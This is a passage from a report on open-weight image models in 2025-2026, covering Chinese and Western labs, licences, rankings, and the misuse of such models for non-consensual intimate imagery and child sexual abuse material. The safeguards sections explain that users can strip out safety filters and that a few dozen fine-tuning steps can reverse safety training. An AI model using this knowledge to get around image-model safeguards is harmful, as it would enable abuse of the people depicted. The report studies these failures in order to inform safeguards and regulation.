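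Black Forest Labs has a better case on editing. Z-Image-Turbo and the HunyuanImage 3.0 weights then available could only generate images from text, while FLUX.2 [dev] could edit and combine ten reference images. All the open-weight models were still behind the best closed ones. GPT Image 1.5 had 1264 points in WaveSpeedAI's table, so it would win about 66% of its comparisons with HunyuanImage 3.0.

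Download counts don't show a clear winner, and they include repeat downloads by the same people and by automated systems. In a March 2026 listing, the Hugging Face release of Z-Image-Turbo by Tongyi-MAI, the Alibaba group behind Z-Image, had 286,000 downloads, and a copy repackaged for ComfyUI had 3.36 million. In November 2025, Black Forest Labs called FLUX.1 [dev] the most popular open image model in the world, without giving a figure. The claim is plausible, because people had had 15 months to make LoRAs for the model. Other developers were also still building on FLUX. Chroma is a retrained FLUX.1 [schnell], and two of the main Chinese models contain a FLUX autoencoder. It is therefore hard to argue that Chinese labs led in derivative models in 2025.

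The Chinese lead was clearest in licences. A business could use HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image or Z-Image without paying or asking permission, but it needed a commercial licence from Black Forest Labs to use FLUX.2 [dev]. Until January 2026, Black Forest Labs' only Apache 2.0 image model was FLUX.1 [schnell], which was by then well over a year old. Tencent was the exception among the Chinese labs, because it released HunyuanImage 3.0 under its own community licence.

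### 2026: stricter licences and new leaders

Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0 in early 2026 as a cloud service, without releasing the weights. The Decoder reported that many users expected the weights to follow, especially because the model had only 7 billion parameters and would have run on home computers. In May the Qwen team published the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that accepts instructions of up to 1,000 tokens and can lay out slides, posters and comics. In one of the first comments on the report's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether the model would ever be open source. On 21 August the page still had no linked model, and Alibaba appears never to have published the weights.

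Alibaba instead published the weights of the next version, Qwen-Image-2.1. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) reported the release on 21 September. The model also has 7 billion parameters, takes up to ten reference images and can make pictures with transparent backgrounds. According to Martindale's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (2026), it makes a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020. The first Qwen-Image had an Apache 2.0 licence, but Qwen-Image-2.1 has a research licence. Businesses need separate permission, as gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026) explains.

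| Model | Developer | Weights published (2026) | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Black Forest Labs | January | 4 or 9 billion | Apache 2.0 (4B), non-commercial (9B) |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | September | 7 billion | Research |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | Black Forest Labs | 15 October | 5.6 billion | FLUX Kommunity License |
| H3-Image | MiniMax | 10 November | 33.1 billion | Community licence, excludes four markets |
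| Nemotron-Labs-Image | Nvidia | 25 November | 30 billion (3 billion active) | Non-commercial research |

HiDream.ai also held back its best model. In late May, its open-weight HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 ranked first among open models on Artificial Analysis. 快科技's *仅次于OpenAI！智象未来图像生成模型评分位列全球第二* (2026) reported that the company's commercial model, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, came second overall two weeks later, behind only OpenAI. In the O1 models' new design, one transformer processes words and raw pixels together, without a separate text encoder or autoencoder. This is meant to avoid losing detail when converting between them.

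The American company Nvidia then took the open-weight lead. In June, its Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image had 1230 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, followed by the HiDream model with 1187 and ERNIE Image, from the Chinese search company Baidu, with 1167. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had 1339. By the autumn, the site also listed a preview of HunyuanImage 3.5 and gave GPT Image 2 only 1171 points, so ratings from June and September can't be compared.

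In October, Black Forest Labs released a small model that can run on graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) ranks the model first in the company's own tests, ahead of Qwen-Image-2.1 and Krea 2, an open-weight model more than twice its size. The new model scored 91 points more than the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 [klein], enough to win about 63% of comparisons. The company attributes some of the model's realism to training on video and sound as well as pictures, since video shows how things move.

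MiniMax, a Chinese company, took a similar route to H3-Image. It removed the sound component from its video model H3 and continued training it on pictures, according to 财经网's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026), which draws on the company's press release. H3-Image accepts 16 reference images, and MiniMax advertises pictures of 4096 × 4096 pixels in ten seconds. On 12 November it ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis for both generating and editing images, 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026) reported. This put a Chinese model back on top, but its licence permits use only outside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, as EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026) reported. People in those places can download the files but may not run them.

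Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image followed two weeks later. It generates a picture as a series of tokens, much as a language model writes text, and a decoder turns the tokens into pixels. Nvidia's full system, which includes this model, beat GPT Image 2 on several benchmarks and lost on two, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026). The suggested setup needs four H100 GPUs, so few people will run it at home.

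The Chinese position was weaker when closed models were included. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5, a closed model, was the best Chinese image model in Arena's ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026, in eleventh place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

### Why so many of the models were Chinese

Chinese labs took the lead partly because the strongest American companies did not release open image models. OpenAI and Google kept theirs on their own servers throughout 2025. Stability AI, once the main Western source of open weights, had lost several leading researchers to Black Forest Labs and a good deal of trust over Stable Diffusion 3. This explains why there was little competition, but not why Chinese companies in particular filled the gap.

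The best-supported reason for publishing weights is that they help sell something else. MiniMax released H3-Image together with a paid service, which charged half price for the largest pictures in the first week. HiDream.ai followed a popular free model with a better commercial one. Alibaba sells its image models through its cloud, and Artificial Analysis lists a Tencent Cloud version of HunyuanImage 3.0. Black Forest Labs describes its own mixture of free and paid models as "open core", so the idea is not specifically Chinese. The difference is probably in what else the companies sell. Alibaba and Tencent have large cloud and app businesses and could afford to let other firms use a strong image model for free. Black Forest Labs earns its money from its models, which would explain why it kept commercial rights to [dev]. This explanation is an inference from how the companies earn money; *Z-Image*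 gives its aim as making good models accessible and cheap.

Competition for developers may have added to the pressure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with an MIT licence, and attracted worldwide attention. HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image, all with similarly permissive licences, appeared within the next eleven months. R1 may have sped up the trend, but Tencent and Zhipu AI had already published image models in 2024, so it did not start it.

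Chinese state policy favoured open AI models, which is sometimes cited as another reason for the lead. It can't have been decisive, because ByteDance kept Seedream closed and Alibaba did the same with Qwen-Image-2.0. Fear of copyright lawsuits also doesn't explain Western caution well, because copyright holders can sue the makers of closed models too, and Black Forest Labs, Krea and Nvidia all published weights.

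The need for models that could write Chinese is much better documented. Alibaba's tests of Qwen-Image had already shown how far behind Western models were, and *Z-Image* reports a score of 93.6% for Z-Image on long Chinese texts, close to Qwen-Image's. Alibaba had a large home market for posters, slides and shop pictures that Western models could not make, and Qwen (2025) promoted the first Qwen-Image mainly for its Chinese text. But this need explains Alibaba's models better than other Chinese labs' models. HiDream-I1 could hardly write Chinese either, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro scored 0.6% on the same test, and even Kolors 2.0, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, scored only 32.9%.

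## Misuse, safeguards and law

Image models that can put a product in a new setting can also make sexual pictures of real people. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes images made with AI. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) links the rise of AI-generated NCII and CSAM to the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that followed a month later, could teach a model a person's face from three to five photographs, so private individuals became targets as well as celebrities. The main US child-protection hotline received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though some of these concern things other than CSAM, such as grooming guides.

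Closed models are also misused when their owners are careless. In January 2026, users of xAI's closed model Grok made 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. But xAI could change Grok for everyone at once, whereas developers of open models cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Which safeguards survive a download

A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, train the model afterwards not to produce them, supply a filter that checks prompts or pictures, and forbid abuse in the licence. Model hubs, the sites where people share models and LoRAs, can also take down versions made for abuse. Only the first two measures change the model's weights.

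A safety filter is a separate program, and anyone who runs the model at home can remove it. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied models advertised for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. Only 45 of the 1,141 full models in its collection included the standard filter for Stable Diffusion, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. In a test of six models with 34 harmful prompts each, the filter flagged 17% of attempts, while a newer method called SteerDiff flagged 96%. Better filters would mainly help companies that run models on their own servers, two of which offered 3,930 of the models in the study.

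Safeguards in the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few dozen training steps often reverse safety training, and that the most durable methods have withstood several hundred steps in outside tests. Much of this evidence comes from language models. For image models, Kamachee and colleagues cite a method that withstood 2,500 steps of training on sexual images and still let the model learn harmless subjects. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

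Licences can be enforced only against people who can be found and sued. Black Forest Labs' licence for its most capable open-weight models bans unlawful use and requires filters, which gives the company grounds to demand that a website or business stop breaking these terms. Z-Image's Apache 2.0 licence and HiDream-I1's MIT licence place no limits on what people use the models for. Tencent's community licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 grants no rights in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

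### What the developers say they did

HiDream.ai and Alibaba both describe removing sexual images from their training data. *HiDream-I1* names a ready-made classifier from LAION, the group behind the dataset used for Stable Diffusion. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes filtering out sexual, violent and other offensive pictures in the first stage of training. For *Z-Image*, a vision-language model scored each picture for unsuitable content. Each description is only a sentence or two long, so it is hard to judge how well the filters worked.

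Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* describes the model's image filters and five methods of post-training in some detail, but mentions no filter for sexual content and no safety training.

Black Forest Labs gives the most detail. For FLUX.1 Kontext, it worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit organisation, to remove known CSAM from its post-training data. It then fine-tuned the model several times to suppress NCII and CSAM, and outside testers examined 21 versions saved during training. The company also filters nude and pornographic pictures out of its pre-training data, according to its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). In its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), it promises in general terms to filter harmful and illegal content.

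Such thin reporting is normal. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 prominent language, image and video models. Eight models' documentation mentioned choosing training data for safety, one model's (OpenAI's gpt-oss) reported tests against harmful fine-tuning, and none described training a model to resist it. FLUX, the only one of the 16 that also appears here, had one to three sentences on data and nothing in the other categories. Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Their table also excludes ordinary safety training, so it does not count Black Forest Labs' fine-tuning.

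Mentioning a safeguard doesn't show that it worked. Alibaba's report on its video model Wan 2.1 includes a sentence about filtering sexual content. Yet Kamachee and colleagues found that Wan accounted for 62% of search results for sexual video models on the hub Civitai and an archive of it, compared with 41% of results for other video models.

### The Cinder evaluation

Black Forest Labs hired an outside company, Cinder, to run a more direct test and published the results in February 2026. Cinder tried about 3,800 prompts on the five open-weight FLUX.2 models and on popular rivals, including models from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some prompts asked openly for NCII or CSAM, and others disguised the request. Tests of image editing started from one or more existing pictures. Human labellers judged the results, for example by checking whether a person was both undressed and identifiable.

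The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as the rival models, and HunyuanImage 3.0 had the most. Post-training had removed 77% to 98% of the failures that Cinder found in earlier versions of FLUX.2. The small [klein] models, which people are most likely to run at home, did best.

These results fit what the developers report about their own work. But Black Forest Labs had an interest in the outcome and published the failure rates only relative to HunyuanImage 3.0's. A failure rate ten times lower could mean 5% instead of 50%, or 0.5% instead of 5%. The comparison also mixes different tests, because Cinder tested editing only on models that could edit.

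The bigger limitation is that Cinder did not test fine-tuned versions. The company expects its safeguards to make harmful fine-tuning harder, but has not shown that they do. LoRAs make up 95% of the models Wang and colleagues collected, so testing only the original weights misses the most common route to misuse.

### What people built

Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs using 99 keywords, then used GPT-5 to classify the resulting models based on their descriptions and sample pictures. By 31 May 2026 they had found 23,947 models advertised for something that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. In a check of 500 models against human judgement, 88% of GPT-5's "harmful" labels were correct.

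Many of these models are legal. About 76% concern sex or nudity and 38% concern copyrighted characters or other intellectual property, with some overlap. The largest group, 17,499 models, covers sexualised poses and similar content. Only three of the seven hubs with published rules restrict such content. The groups closest to non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material are much smaller, with 935 models that imitate real people and 1,105 that concern minors in sexual contexts.

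The table shows the counts for the main base models, which are the models people fine-tuned. Illustrious is an illustration model derived from SDXL. The monthly rates are the counts divided by the approximate number of months since release.

| Base model | Models found | Months since release | Models per month | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrious | 7,917 | 20 | 396 | 7 GB |
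| Z-Image | 830 | 6 | 138 | 12 GB |
| FLUX.1 | 1,844 | 22 | 84 | 24 GB |
| FLUX.2 | 116 | 6 | 19 | 8 to 64 GB |
| Qwen-Image | 148 | 10 | 15 | 40 GB |
| Chroma | 39 | 10 | 4 | 18 GB |
| HiDream | 4 | 14 | 0.3 | 34 GB |
| HunyuanImage | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 160 GB |

FLUX.1 has more than twice as many entries as Z-Image, but Z-Image gained them about 1.6 times as fast. The faster rate doesn't prove that Z-Image is more popular for misuse, because people may make most of their LoRAs soon after a release, and FLUX.1's average includes later months when newer models had replaced it. Wang and colleagues count each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate entry. They don't give the total number of LoRAs for each base model, so the share made for restricted purposes is unknown.

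The models' memory requirements fit the figures better than the developer's country does. The three fastest-growing groups are based on models that run on ordinary home graphics cards, while almost nobody adapted HunyuanImage 3.0, the model that failed Cinder's tests most often. Country explains little, since Chinese companies made both Z-Image, which has the highest rate among the newer models, and HunyuanImage, which has the lowest.

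But memory can't be the whole explanation. Chroma needs less memory than FLUX.1 yet has few entries, perhaps because it had fewer users or because an uncensored model needs fewer add-ons. FLUX.2's smallest version, [klein], needs less memory than Z-Image and has the same permissive licence, but the whole FLUX.2 family has only 116 entries. Black Forest Labs' safeguards may have discouraged people, but [klein] also came out two months after Z-Image, and people may have preferred Z-Image.

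### Do developers' choices matter?

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who train a realistic model on sexual images and release its weights without adequate safeguards foreseeably contribute to abuse. Their paper is mainly about video models, but its best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on barely filtered web images and removed adult content from the training data for the second. It did not say whether or how it filtered the data for the third, SDXL.

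On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 models tagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work for the first generation, 186 for the second and 19,015 for SDXL. The second generation was unpopular overall, so the raw counts exaggerate the effect of filtering. The ratio of these models to ordinary ones is a fairer measure. It was about one to two for the first generation, one to five for the second and two to three for SDXL. This pattern suggests that filtering helped, though changes to the models' design may also have contributed.

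Filtering the data also led users to complain that the second generation was censored, and some abandoned it for that reason. A developer that filters its data therefore risks losing users to competitors that don't.

One objection is that a single developer's caution changes nothing, because older models already make this abuse possible. The counts from Wang and colleagues partly support this, since 73% of the models they found are based on Illustrious, Pony (another SDXL derivative) or the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. Safer releases in 2025 would not have removed any of these.

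Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles still prevent some harm, especially when many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this with online piracy, where removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find copies. The comparison is imperfect, but their argument is persuasive for new capabilities. A model that edits a photograph from a single instruction makes abuse easier than one that needs a LoRA for each victim, and its developer can still decide how to release it.

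### Moderation on model hubs

Civitai, the largest hub for sexual image models, tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, many of its models appeared on an archive site that has no published content policy. This was probably closer to copying than to the migration Wang and colleagues describe, because the archive collects models from other hubs and many of the originals stayed where they were. New models on Civitai in the study's categories hardly fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

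In May, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people. According to Kamachee and colleagues, people then organised to upload more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Some remained there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them, they report. In May 2026, the archive still gave access to 997 models in Wang and colleagues' collection that Civitai had removed.

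Much of the archive was stored on Hugging Face, in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had a missing or empty description, which made them hard for moderators to notice. If hubs shared digital fingerprints of the files they removed, Hugging Face could find exact copies without relying on names or descriptions.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) identifies 11 kinds of technology that support AI-generated NCII, from training datasets to search engines, app stores and payment processors. Civitai's ban shows why the list extends beyond models, because payment companies could pressure the hub without controlling the weights.

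### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules apply mainly to services. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to prevent illegal content. Since September 2025, services have also had to put hidden labels in the files of AI-generated pictures and, in some cases, visible labels on the pictures. The 2023 rules exempt developers who do not offer a service to the public in mainland China. Someone who downloads Z-Image in Berlin and runs it at home is therefore outside these rules, and the weights do not add the labels automatically.

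The United Kingdom has gone further in targeting the people who make images and tools. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an offence of making, or asking someone to make, an intimate image of an adult without consent. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence fits a LoRA made to generate CSAM much better than a general model such as Qwen-Image.

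A safety tester who gets a model to generate CSAM may be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests legally.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models released since 2 August 2025, and gives developers of older models until August 2027 to comply. Alibaba released Qwen-Image on 4 August 2025, two days after the duties took effect. The European Commission's guidelines use 10^23 training operations as an indicative threshold for general-purpose models, and explicitly include models that generate images from text.

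Z-Image's training took 314,000 hours on H800 processors. An H800 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training used 40% of that speed, a typical figure for large training runs, the total was

314,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^23 operations,

or about four and a half times the threshold. Z-Image would fall below the threshold only if training used less than 9% of the processors' maximum speed. It is also far below 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk and adds stricter duties.

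Z-Image's Apache 2.0 licence exempts Alibaba from some of the paperwork, but Alibaba must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models limited to non-commercial or research use, such as FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen-Image-2.1. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) found no list of data sources and no technical paper for FLUX.2 [dev]. Black Forest Labs (2026) mentions safety filtering in its training data summary for FLUX 3.

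The guidelines may also explain why Tencent excludes the EU from its licence. If a developer clearly rules out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties. People who fine-tune a model count as its developer only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For Z-Image, the threshold would be about 105,000 H800 hours, so the duties do not apply to people who make LoRAs.

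None of these duties deals directly with NCII. In 2026 the European Parliament and the EU's governments supported adding a ban on AI systems that generate NCII or CSAM. Such a ban is easier to apply to a "nudifier" app, which exists to undress people in photographs, than to a general model that someone else has modified.

### The United States

The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not prohibit making such images without publishing them. Almost all states have their own laws, but Ding and colleagues note that several punish the "creation" of such images without specifying who counts as the creator.

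Arkansas is one state whose law clearly covers developers. Under a 2025 statute, its attorney general can sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make illegal deepfakes if the company lacked "reasonable safeguards". The details that Black Forest Labs publishes about its training and testing could help it defend such a case. HunyuanImage 3.0's technical report contains nothing comparable that Tencent could cite.
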